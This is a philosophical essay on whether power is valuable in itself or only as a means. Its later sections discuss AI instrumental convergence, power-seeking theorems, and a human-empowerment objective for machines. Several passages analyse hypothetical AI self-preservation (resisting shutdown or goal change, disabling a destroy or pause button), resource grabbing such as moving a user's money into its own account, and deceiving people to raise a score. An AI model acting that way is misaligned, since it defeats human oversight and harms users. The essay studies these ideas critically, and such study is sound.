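In their abstract, Bartling and colleagues begin with the philosophical claim that decision rights may be "valuable for their own sake" and report that most of their subjects "intrinsically value" them. The finding doesn't establish the claim, because the experiments count a value as intrinsic if the payoffs don't account for it. Someone who pays to choose because she enjoys choosing, or because a stranger's choice would annoy her, would count as valuing control intrinsically, even though she may want it only as a means to feeling better. One could test this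 by offering her a choice that she would enjoy just as much but that secretly had no effect. If she would mind learning that it had no effect, she wanted more than the feeling.

The second gap is that even an employee who wants control for its own sake may be wrong to, like Langton's miser with his money. Owens and colleagues note that a person who loses money through a false belief is clearly worse off, but one who gives it up for something she prefers may not be. Buffat and colleagues, writing about firms, call the same willingness to pay a distortion, because a firm cares about the result and not about who decided. If control is good in itself, an employee who pays to keep a decision gets something worth having, though her employer may bear the cost.

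What people value could still be evidence of what is valuable. Any argument that happiness or friendship is good seems to rely at some point on the fact that people care about it on reflection. In the survey by Ferreira et al., an overwhelming majority of participants attached intrinsic value to freedom. This is useful evidence because they judged other people's options rather than their own, so their answers are closer to a judgement that freedom is good than to a personal desire for it.

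But such evidence is weaker if control is so useful that people would have come to want it anyway. This objection isn't decisive, because avoiding pain is useful too, and few people conclude that pain is bad only for its effects. A better test is whether people still want control when they see clearly what they give up for it and that it brings them nothing else. In the quiz experiment, people who saw the stated chances when choosing bet on themselves about five percentage points less often than people who saw only the questions, a weakly significant difference. Some of the desire for control may therefore fade when people see what they give up, though many still paid for it.

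The people who paid to avoid control make it hard to draw a conclusion about value directly from these results. If paying to choose is evidence that choosing is good in itself, the 27.1 per cent who paid not to choose are evidence that it is bad in itself. Someone who believes that power is good for everyone must say that these people are mistaken and explain why those who paid for control are not. The results fit more easily with Mill's view that the value of power depends on whether a person wants it.

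## When is it worth giving something up to keep options open?

Someone who cares only about results would give something up to keep a decision open if they might learn something before making it. Economists have worked out how much they should give up. The more of power's appeal we can explain by this value of keeping options open, the less reason we have to think that power is also good in itself.

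### The valley

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year dealt with irreversible decisions, such as building over a wilderness.

Suppose a council can develop a valley now, for a benefit of 10, and the change would be permanent. Keeping the valley wild is worth 16 if a rare plant there yields a useful drug and 0 if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A study due next year will show which is true. The council could wait for the study before deciding, but the delay would lower the benefit of development to 9.

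One way to decide is to compare averages. Preserving the valley is worth (16 + 0)/2 = 8 on average, which is less than 10, so the council should build. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages in this way. But a council that waits can preserve the valley if the plant is useful and develop it if not:

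- Developing now gives 10.
- Waiting and acting on the study gives (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5.
- Waiting without learning anything gives 9, because developing late is still better than preserving the valley for an average of 8.

Being able to act on what it learns is therefore worth 12.5 − 9 = 3.5 to the council. Economists call this the quasi-option value. The council's net gain from waiting is only 12.5 − 10 = 2.5, because delay alone reduces the value by 1. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that writers on finance, following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, use "option value" for a net gain of this kind, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

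Waiting can be the worse choice even when quasi-option value is positive. If the delay cut the benefit of development from 10 to 3, waiting for the study would give (16 + 3)/2 = 9.5, and waiting without it would give 8. The ability to act on the study would still be worth 1.5, but the council should build at once, because that gives 10. Waiting is better here only if late development is worth more than 4.

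None of this requires the council to dislike risk. As Fisher shows, it follows from a general mathematical fact. If P is the value of preserving the valley, D is the value of developing it later and E stands for an average, then

E[max(P, D)] ≥ max(E[P], E[D]).

A person who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as one who has to choose beforehand. In the valley example, choosing afterward yields 12.5 on average and choosing beforehand yields 9.

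### A council that ignores the study

Suppose next year's council has promised the land to a builder and will develop it whatever the study shows. Waiting then gives only 9, without the extra 3.5, and the town loses 1 by the delay. If the later council will act on the study with probability p, waiting is worth 9 + 3.5p, which is more than 10 only if p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

The study also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. If it were right only 55 per cent of the time, the valley would be worth 0.55 × 16 = 8.8 on average even after a favourable report. The council should still develop it for 9, so the study would be useless. Waiting is worthwhile only if the study is right more than about 69 per cent of the time.

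Fisher concludes that postponing a decision has value only because one expects to learn something, and that the information has value only because one can still choose. Ada's sluice gate, likewise, was worth 8 tonnes a year in an uncertain climate because she could see the weather before deciding whether to open it. If she had to fix it open or shut for the whole season at sowing time, she would leave it shut and gain nothing from having it.

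The result also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the council could find out about the plant only by building a road into the valley, it would learn nothing by waiting and might do better to build a short road first.

Preserving something can also involve permanent losses. OECD guidance notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as its effects, and mentions investment in fishing fleets, since a trawler is of little use for anything but fishing. If protecting the valley meant building an expensive dam upstream, the council would give up options either way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* emphasises that reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how far the effects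 would fade on their own and how far people could undo them. The easier it would be to restore the valley, the less reason the council has to wait.

### Not knowing what one will want

The council didn't know what the valley was worth. People can also be unsure about their own future tastes, which is the subject of Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Kreps considers how a person ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will later choose one. He assumes that her ranking is complete and consistent, and that it meets two further conditions:

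- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu made by removing items from it.
- If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, then adding them to a larger version of that menu makes no difference either.

Anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she were using the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max uₛ(x), with x in A.

Here A is the menu, s is one of her possible future tastes, and uₛ(x) is the value of item x to her if she turns out to have that taste. For each taste, she takes the value of the best item on the menu, and then she adds up these values.

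Suppose a woman is booking a holiday months ahead and doesn't know whether she will be tired or restless by then. The values below already allow for how likely each mood is.

| Holiday | If tired | If restless |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 8 | 3 |
| Mountains | 2 | 9 |
| City | 5 | 5 |

Booking the beach now is worth 8 + 3 = 11, and booking the mountains is also worth 11. A ticket that lets her choose between them on the day is worth 8 + 9 = 17, so she should give up as much as 6 for it. The value of an extra option depends on which options she already has. Adding the city to that ticket adds no value, because the city isn't her favourite in either mood. But if her ticket offered only the beach, adding the city would raise its value from 11 to 13.

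Flexibility is valuable here, but only as a means. Every number in the sum is the value of a holiday she would take in some mood, and nothing is added for being able to choose. If she were certain to be tired, the beach-or-mountains ticket would be worth only as much as a ticket to the beach, and we would again value the set by its best member. She would also get the full 17 if a travel agent who could always tell her mood on the day chose the right place for her.

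### When an extra option does harm

For people who meet Kreps's conditions, an extra option never makes things worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who does not meet them. In the morning she would prefer a vegetarian lunch, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant so that she can't order one. Their formula for the value of a menu is

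U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y in A.

The function u measures how good each dish is for her when nothing tempts her, and v measures how tempting it is. She chooses the dish with the highest total of u and v. Resisting temptation makes her worse off by the difference in v between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one she eats.

Lecture slides from Columbia University give salad a u of 4 and a v of 0, fish 2 and 1, and a burger 1 and 4. The formula then gives these results:

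- With only salad on the menu, she gets 4.
- With salad and fish, she still eats the salad, but resisting the fish costs her 1, so she gets 3.
- With salad and a burger, she gives in and eats the burger, and gets 1.

The fish makes her worse off even though she doesn't eat it. In older theories of self-control, a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, so removing the burger helps her morning self but hurts her lunchtime self. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout, so removing the burger simply makes her better off.

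*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) reports an experiment that looked for people who want to avoid temptations they expect to resist. Participants earned money for a tedious attention task, during which they might be able to give up some of their earnings to read a sensational story about someone else in the room. Depending on how strictly they are classified, 23 to 36 per cent most preferred having no access to the story, but preferred having the choice to being certain to receive it. Nearly all of them expected to resist. Only 2.5 per cent of participants ranked the three possibilities as standard theories of changing preferences predict. Toussaert gave the choice to some randomly selected participants, whatever they had asked for. Only one of those who had wanted to avoid the temptation and expected to resist it read the story, compared with over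 20 per cent of the others.

For these people, having an option they didn't use was worse than not having it. They wanted to avoid the effort of resisting it, so this doesn't show that power is bad in itself. They also valued the power to remove the option in advance.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by limiting their own options even when nothing tempts them. In his example, a house buyer makes a large bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. Suppose he values the house at £200,000 and the seller would accept £160,000. If he would lose £50,000 for paying more than £165,000, any higher price would cost him over £215,000. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept £165,000 or lose the sale. The bet gives the buyer more power over the price by limiting his options. So the number of options someone has can be a poor measure of their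 power when other people respond to those options.

In "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982), Gerald Dworkin argues that an extra option can hurt people even if they don't have to take it. Pomona College's teaching notes on the article give the example of contraception and abortion, which made women responsible for deciding whether to have a child conceived outside marriage and reduced the pressure on men to marry. The notes leave open whether women became worse off as a result. In another example, a college that is relaxed about alcohol may create unwelcome pressure to drink, since students can no longer refuse by saying that the rules forbid it.

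Hurka saw that kind of refusal as a reason to value having options, because the student is responsible for more of what happens. She may find the responsibility a burden. She and Hurka could both be right if being responsible is good for her in one way and the pressure from her friends is bad for her in another. But anyone who thinks extra options are good in themselves has to accept that they can still leave a person worse off overall.

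There is less evidence that simply having many options does harm. *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* describes three attempts, with 850 participants in total, to repeat experiments that had reported large effects of too much choice. None found an effect.

### The wine that nobody drinks

An option can also be worthless because its owner always has a reason to use it later. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it, since waiting always makes it better.

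Suppose the owner will live forever, and the wine is worth 1 after one year, 2 after two years, and so on. No year is the best one to drink it, because he would always do better to wait one more. But if he always waits, he never drinks the wine and gets nothing, which is worse than drinking it in any year.

In the valley, the council gave up 1 by waiting and then made a better decision. The owner of the wine never decides to drink it, so he gets nothing from his power to enjoy good wine, even though that power grows every year. Someone who thinks power is good in itself could say that he has at least had the power all along, but that seems much less valuable than drinking the wine.

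Pollock later concluded, in *Plans and Decisions* (2005), that rational planning cannot be a search for the best possible plan. He proposed treating it as an endless process of improving plans. It seems sensible for the owner of the wine to pick a year that is good enough and keep to it, even though a later one would have been better.

In practice, there is usually a best date to drink the bottle, because bottles break and owners die. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the bottle will break, a plan to drink it after n years has an expected value of n × 0.95ⁿ, which peaks at about 7.2 at 19 or 20 years. People can still wait too long. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the journalists Dorothy Gaiter and John Brecher heard from so many readers who were saving a treasured bottle that in 2000 they started Open That Bottle Night, held each year on the last Saturday in February. A fixed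 date stops people from waiting for a better occasion that may never come.

### Giving now or later

Donors face a similar problem, because they can give money away now or invest it and give more later. The economist Philip Trammell compared these options in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). If donors don't expect to learn more about where to give, the choice depends roughly on whether their investments will grow faster than the cost of doing good.

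Suppose investments grow by 5 per cent a year and the cost of saving a life rises by 3 per cent. After a century, the same donation would save

(1.05 / 1.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.8

times as many lives. But a fund may also lose everything to war, confiscation or dishonest trustees. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this each year, the expected gain falls from 6.8 times to 2.5 times. If the chance is 2 per cent, it falls to about 0.9, and the donor should give now. The answer can therefore depend on a difference in risk that is very hard to estimate a hundred years ahead.

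The "RPTP" in Trammell's title is the rate of pure time preference, which measures how much less people value a benefit merely because it comes later. Interest partly compensates savers for this impatience. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live earns the same interest without being impatient, so investing may suit her better than it suits most people.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell argues that someone who funds a public good alongside less patient people also has to consider how her spending will affect theirs. If she pays for a clinic today, the others may spend less on it. Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) finds that in many circumstances patient donors would invest all their money for a substantial time rather than spend any of it.

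Trammell thought in 2018 that the prospect of learning mattered far more than any of this, because nobody had a good way to forecast the long-run effects of a donation. The valley example supports waiting for better information, but only if someone will eventually act on it. If the trustees expect every year to know more the next, they could keep waiting indefinitely, like the owner of the wine. Benjamin Franklin avoided this by setting a date. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, he left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years after his death, and in 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million.

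Most foundations have no such date. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, reports that American philanthropic institutions control more than a trillion dollars. They pay no tax on their investment earnings, so the longer they keep their money, the more the tax breaks are worth. Galle argues that the law strongly encourages them to save even when current needs are great. A foundation's large reserves are therefore weak evidence that its trustees are waiting to learn something.

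Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, describes a case that separates investing from keeping control. A donor with $10 billion could give it now to poor people, who then invest it in an index fund that grows by 7 per cent a year. By 2126 they or their heirs would have about $8.7 trillion, the same amount the donor's foundation would have if it earned the same return. So the growth gives the donor no reason to keep the money. She might still have one if her trustees would know who needed it most in 2126, or if she thought the recipients would spend it badly. Either way, she has to believe that her trustees would make better decisions than the recipients and their heirs.

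### What is left over

Most of the power people seek is power over an uncertain future, and anyone who wants good results has reason enough to want it. This explains why sensible people may hold savings or influence for years without using them, and why they may mind losing an option more than missing a single chance to use it. It doesn't explain why anyone would want an option they were certain they would never use.

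Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, gives the example of Ann, who would never criticise her government because she believes in being loyal to it no matter what. The freedom to criticise it is therefore no use to her as a means, and it adds nothing to the value of her options in Kreps's formula. Yet many people would object if the government took this freedom away from her, and Sher suggests that their objection may lead them to think the freedom has intrinsic value.

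However, the objection may be to what the government did rather than to Ann having one fewer option. Suppose instead that a storm cut the only telephone line she could have used to complain, and that she never used the line or noticed it was down. It is much less obvious that she has lost anything. If she hasn't, the government example gives a reason to object to the government's power over Ann, but it doesn't show that her own unused power was good in itself.

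People's choices between menus also can't show whether they value options in themselves or only as a means, because Kreps proved only that they choose *as if* they were unsure of their future tastes. Sher also describes an intrinsic measure of freedom, which adds up the value of being able to bring about various things, such as a fast journey or a cheap one. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showed that this measure has the same mathematical form as a preference for flexibility. So a woman who was certain to be tired, but liked being *able* to go to the mountains, might rank holiday tickets just as someone unsure of her mood would. Sher proposes a weighted average of the two kinds of value, in which the weights are a matter of moral judgement.

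People's later choices are more informative. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) works out when the future tastes that would explain a person's wish for options match the tastes she later shows in her choices. If a traveller pays extra every year to keep the mountains available but always goes to the beach, the tastes that would explain her payments do not match the ones she shows. She may be bad at predicting her moods, or unusually cautious about a mood that has never come. If she understands her moods perfectly and still pays, she must want the option for some reason other than the chance of using it.

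The experiment by Freundt and colleagues comes close to this case. On average, participants paid far more to choose between two equally attractive lotteries than the choice was worth to them in practice, so uncertainty about their own tastes would explain only a small part of what they paid. The rest reflects a preference for choosing for oneself, like that of a traveller who would turn down the agent who always knew her mood so that she could choose the holiday herself.

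## Why does power serve almost any goal, and can it stand in for goals we do not know?

A traveller who doesn't know what mood she will be in has reason to buy a flexible ticket. Someone who doesn't know her tastes could also predict that she will probably want one, because it would suit so many tastes. AI researchers have taken this reasoning furthest, because they want to predict how a machine will behave without knowing exactly which goals it learned in training. Some have also proposed that machines should aim to increase people's power when they lack information about what people want.

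### Useful for nearly everything

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable machines with very different goals would all have reasons to survive, improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats Stuart Russell's point that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine built to make paperclips also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to destroying paperclips, since that would leave fewer of them. Tarsney adds that many if not all of these means are kinds of power.

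If power serves almost any goal, the fact that people pursue it is weak evidence that it is good in itself, because even someone who cared only about coffee would have reason to pursue it. People's pursuit of power also isn't evidence that it is *only* a means, since a useful thing can also be good in itself.

### Averaging over goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a set of states that an agent moves between, collecting a reward in each. A goal is a way of assigning rewards to states. The power an agent has in a state is how well it could do from there if it always acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the formula as

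Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state s, V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards, and E is the average over possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, because power concerns only what the agent can still affect. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

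Suppose one path leads to a single final outcome and another leads to a choice among three. The agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches, and each outcome has an independent random value between 0 and 1. The formula then gives the average value of the best reachable outcome, which is n/(n + 1) for n outcomes. The first path has a power of 1/2 and the second a power of 3/4. This is the same calculation as Kreps's for the holiday tickets, with possible goals in place of possible moods. Extra outcomes soon add very little. Going from one outcome to three raises power by more than going from three to a hundred.

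Turner and colleagues' theorems don't depend on this particular way of drawing values. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 9, 5, 4 and 1 to an agent, but we don't know which is which. In 18 of the 24 ways to match values to outcomes, the 9 lies on the path with three outcomes, so the agent should take that path. More generally, the theorems show that if one state offers a copy of everything that another offers, then at least as many of these rearrangements give the first state more power than the second as give it less. In suitable environments, moving to the first state is also optimal at least as often as moving to the second.

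Shutdown is like the path with a single outcome, because a machine that has shut down stays that way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* therefore concludes that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Real machines don't act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that similar tendencies arise in many suboptimal decision-makers, provided that someone could redirect them towards different goals.

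### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

The fact that power would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't imply that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him too, but he won't try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. It would likewise be irrational for a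 machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible to accumulate resources first, because that would delay the milk. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments also need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

The second claim does not imply the third either. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks most would find ruling it unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

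He also doubts that the theorems establish even the second claim. He imagines adding a region called Dreamland to a machine's environment. A machine that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among a huge number of states, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorems imply that for most goals the machine should go there. If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then counting states does little to help us predict how an agent will behave when it faces shutdown. Counting options had the same problem in the example of a train and two cars of different colours.

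Thorstad's other objection concerns the rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these values, he should rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would multiply the rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same would be true of a machine that had learned morality reasonably well. As part of his case that machines can learn morality, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real opportunities. But his main point holds, because the theorems count possible goals and don't show which ones training produces.

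### What random goals imply

Tarsney and Gallow both ask how an agent would choose if we knew almost nothing about its goals. Tarsney compares positions by the chances of different outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. He assumes only that we have no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another, that we can't rule out any goals, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. There are several ways in which one position can then give more power than another:

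| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | How likely an agent with random goals is to choose it |
|---|---|
| It offers everything the weaker one does, and more | More likely than the weaker one |
| It extends what the weaker one offers in every direction | Certain |
| It would offer everything the weaker one does, and more, if some outcomes swapped places | At least as likely as the weaker one |
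| It would extend what the weaker one offers in every direction, if some outcomes swapped places | More likely than the weaker one |

In the second row, the stronger position lets the agent make whichever outcomes it likes at least slightly more probable than the weaker position would. Money comes close to this, since people can use it for so many purposes. An agent would give something up, or run a small risk, to gain this kind of power. But real choices rarely fit either of the first two rows, because taking one opportunity usually means losing another. The last two rows cover more choices, since they don't require the stronger position to offer the same outcomes as the weaker one.

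The positions that the table leaves out are a deeper problem. Suppose a trainee will get one of four jobs by lot. She can either veto one job, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or favour one job, which gives her a 1/2 chance of it and a 1/6 chance of each of the rest. A job she likes is worth 1 to her, and any other job is worth 0. If she likes every job except one, the veto guarantees her a value of 1, while favouring a job gives her an expected value of only 5/6. If she likes only one job, the veto gives her an expected value of 1/3 and favouring gives her 1/2. So we can't tell which position would serve her better unless we know something about her tastes.

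Tarsney uses an example of this form to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. We could still score every position without considering goals, for instance by averaging the highest probability the agent could give to each possible event, but a higher score wouldn't always mean a more useful position. So if someone who thinks power is good in itself measures a person's power without considering her goals, gaining power by that measure may sometimes leave her less able to get what she wants.

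Gallow is more sceptical about instrumental convergence. He finds that an agent with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, and that give it more choices later. But he finds no such bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving its own abilities. He and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because Tarsney supposes that an agent who stays alive could get the same results as if it had died by doing nothing, so survival only adds options. Without that assumption, living and dying lead to different futures, and random desires might favour either.

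Even the bias towards having more choices later doesn't determine whether an agent will seek power. In a comment on a draft, Gallow (*Instrumental Convergence?*) explains that a second bias works against it. An early step that opens up more choices is part of more possible plans, which makes it more likely that one of them is best. But those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

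Instrumental convergence is most informative about agents who could have nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this power would tempt most agents unless seeking it had serious downsides or they already expected to do very well without it. The theory predicts much less in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power and pursuing power means giving up a quiet private life.

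A person can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power tends to limit another's when people want different things and won't give way.

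### When training rewards the means

John Stuart Mill thought that people who first want money for what it buys can come to want it for itself. Something similar can happen with machines. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that the agent was very simple and doubts that a more capable one, trained on a far wider range of material, would make the same mistake.

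Turner has argued that training could give machines a general disposition to gain power, even when no larger plan requires it. Engineers reward machines for completing tasks reliably, and gaining money, access or computing capacity helps with many tasks, so training will often reinforce behaviour that gains power. A machine with this disposition could be dangerous without having a secret long-term goal. For example, it might reserve more computing capacity than its experiments need, or move some of its user's money into its own account, just in case.

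A critic replied that this is hard to distinguish from seeking power as a means to other goals. A useful assistant should keep something in reserve, since computers fail and plans go wrong. People buy insurance without knowing which accident they will have, but that doesn't mean they value insurance for its own sake. On this view, a habit of gaining spare resources is just how a machine pursues its other goals when it can't calculate every step.

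Turner thinks there is a difference, because the machine he has in mind isn't following a larger plan that calls for more power. But the behaviour would often look the same in both cases, so watching a machine gain resources during a task doesn't show which disposition it has. A better test, like Ada's farm in a country where rain is certain, would give a machine a task that extra resources plainly can't help with, and enough information to work this out. If the machine still gave up part of its reward to get those resources, insurance would be a poor explanation, but habit would remain a possible one, as it was for the people who paid to choose between two equally good lotteries. Even if a machine did seek power for its own sake, we would learn something about its training rather than about whether power is good.

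### Power as a goal for machines

Other researchers want machines to increase human power deliberately. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment, which is the amount of information an agent could transmit to its surroundings through its actions. It is defined without reference to the agent's goals. If someone has eight buttons and each reliably produces a different result, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If every button does the same thing, or the results are random whatever she presses, she has none.

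Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, think that power has more to do with being able to attain goals. They avoid relying on people's actual goals, because these change and are hard to identify. Instead, they count all the goals someone might have, using the formula

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Here g is a possible goal and C(g) is roughly the chance that she would attain it if it were hers, reduced if it would take a long time. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how other people are likely to behave. ζ must be more than 1, which makes reliable abilities count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different prizes in all, has at best a 1/2 chance of any given prize, so her power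 is log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

To avoid favouring people who already have a lot of power, they combine different people's scores as

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power).

A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 1 and two people each have one bit of power, which is a single choice between two certain outcomes, the total is 0. If one of them loses that choice, the total falls below 0 however much the other gains.

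But this protection weakens as the population grows. With three people who have one bit each, the total is −log₂ 1.5, or about −0.58. If one loses her only choice while the other two rise to three bits, the total rises to −log₂ 1.25, or about −0.32, so by this measure the group is better off. For gains to a million others never to outweigh one person's last choice, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham motivate their strong aversion to inequality partly by minimal individual rights, but if gains to enough other people can outweigh such a right, it is weaker than many people would want.

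The machine would then act to keep the total high over time, with further penalties for uneven or uncertain power. It would usually choose higher-scoring actions but wouldn't maximize the score, because the measure may leave out something important.

Heitzig and Potham worked out how such a machine would behave in several simple situations. A machine that maximised Klyubin's measure would offer people as many options as it could, whereas theirs would stop adding options when more would cause too many mistakes. If a person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time and is very patient, it would ask her to confirm an order once before carrying it out. It would also commit in advance to responding predictably to her instructions, since that helps her plan.

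In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) put a simulated person behind a locked door in a small grid. A robot in the grid had no information about which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. This shows that a machine can help a person without knowing their goal, at least where almost any goal would require opening the same door.

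Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. If the machine had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also disable the pause button if it expected people to use it too often, or if they depended heavily on the machine. And it might give people false beliefs about one another if that would help them coordinate. In each case it would reduce people's control over something important to reach a higher total.

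### When the stand-in fails

Counting possible goals works best when the same means serve nearly all of them, as the key did. Suppose a robot can open only one of two doors for a woman. The first leads to the room where her daughter is, and the second leads to eight empty rooms. If reaching each room counts as one goal, the first door gives her 0 bits of power and the second gives her 3. A machine with no information about people might well open the second door. Giving more weight to goals that people are likely to have could correct this, but the machine would then need some information about what people want.

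The list of goals matters even when nobody's tastes are unusual. Suppose the trainee has four possible goals, each to get a different one of the four jobs. With ζ = 2, and ignoring delays and mistakes, the formula gives the position with the veto a score of log₂ (4 × 1/9), or −1.2 bits, and the position that lets her favour one job log₂ (4 × 1/4), or 0 bits. So being able to favour a job gives her more power. But *avoiding* a particular job is also a possible goal, and if we add the four goals of this kind, the veto scores 2.2 bits and favouring scores 1.9, so the veto gives her more power. As we would expect from Tarsney's proof, the formula can't be neutral between easy and hard tastes, and whoever draws up the list decides which of them count for more.

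Heitzig and Potham themselves call for independent tests of how the choice of possible goals and the level of detail in the machine's model of the world could mislead it.

Their main reason for using power is that people's goals are uncertain, so power can stand in for ends the machine doesn't know. But they also mention a duty to empower others, and their formula makes power an end, since the machine would increase it even if it knew what someone wanted. These two readings of the objective lead to different choices once the uncertainty is gone. Suppose a machine is certain that a man wants tea and always will, and it must decide whether to spend a little of his tea money on keeping coffee in the cupboard as well. It should spend the money on tea if power is only a stand-in, but it has some reason to buy the coffee if power is good in itself.

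Heitzig and Potham suggest that a machine could gradually replace its long list of possible goals with estimates of a person's actual ones. If it learned quickly, it would become an ordinary assistant, while a slower learner would keep protecting options that the person might never use. Someone could prefer the slower machine without believing that power has intrinsic value, because the estimates might be wrong or the person might have a change of mind. But a designer who was sure that the person would not drink coffee, and still wanted the machine to buy it, would need a reason unrelated to what the person will drink.

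## Is wanting to make a difference the same as wanting the world to be better?

People who want to do good often want influence too, and many describe their aim as making a difference. They may mean only that they want the world to be better, in which case they want power as a means to better outcomes. Or they may have a difference-making preference, which means they want their *own* contribution to be larger. This is closer to wanting power for its own sake, because they care that the good results are their doing.

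In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that wanting to make a difference and wanting the world to be better can lead to different choices, and that only the second is pure benevolence. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one thing to another exactly when the first is better. Peter Singer and MacAskill have written about doing good as making the most difference one can. Describing it this way is harmless as long as it leads to the same actions as benevolence. But benevolence gives everyone the same aim, whereas if you and I each want to make the bigger contribution, our aims conflict.

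### Who jumps in?

Two passers-by, Abdullah and Jacinta, see a child about to drown in a pond. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed to save the child. Jacinta is so keen to be the rescuer that she jumps in before he can.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Abdullah would have had a 95 per cent chance of saving the child and Jacinta has an 80 per cent chance. If she succeeds, she has saved a life herself, which Greaves and colleagues call her direct causal impact. But they think a benevolent person should ask how much better the outcome is if she acts than if she does nothing. By acting, Jacinta lowers the child's chance of survival by 15 percentage points, so if she wanted to make the most difference in this sense, she would stay on the bank.

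The same distinction matters in choosing a career. In a talk on the paper, Greaves describes an animal lover who could work in a shelter, or take a job in a bank and donate enough to pay three shelter workers. At the bank she would work further from the animals but help more of them.

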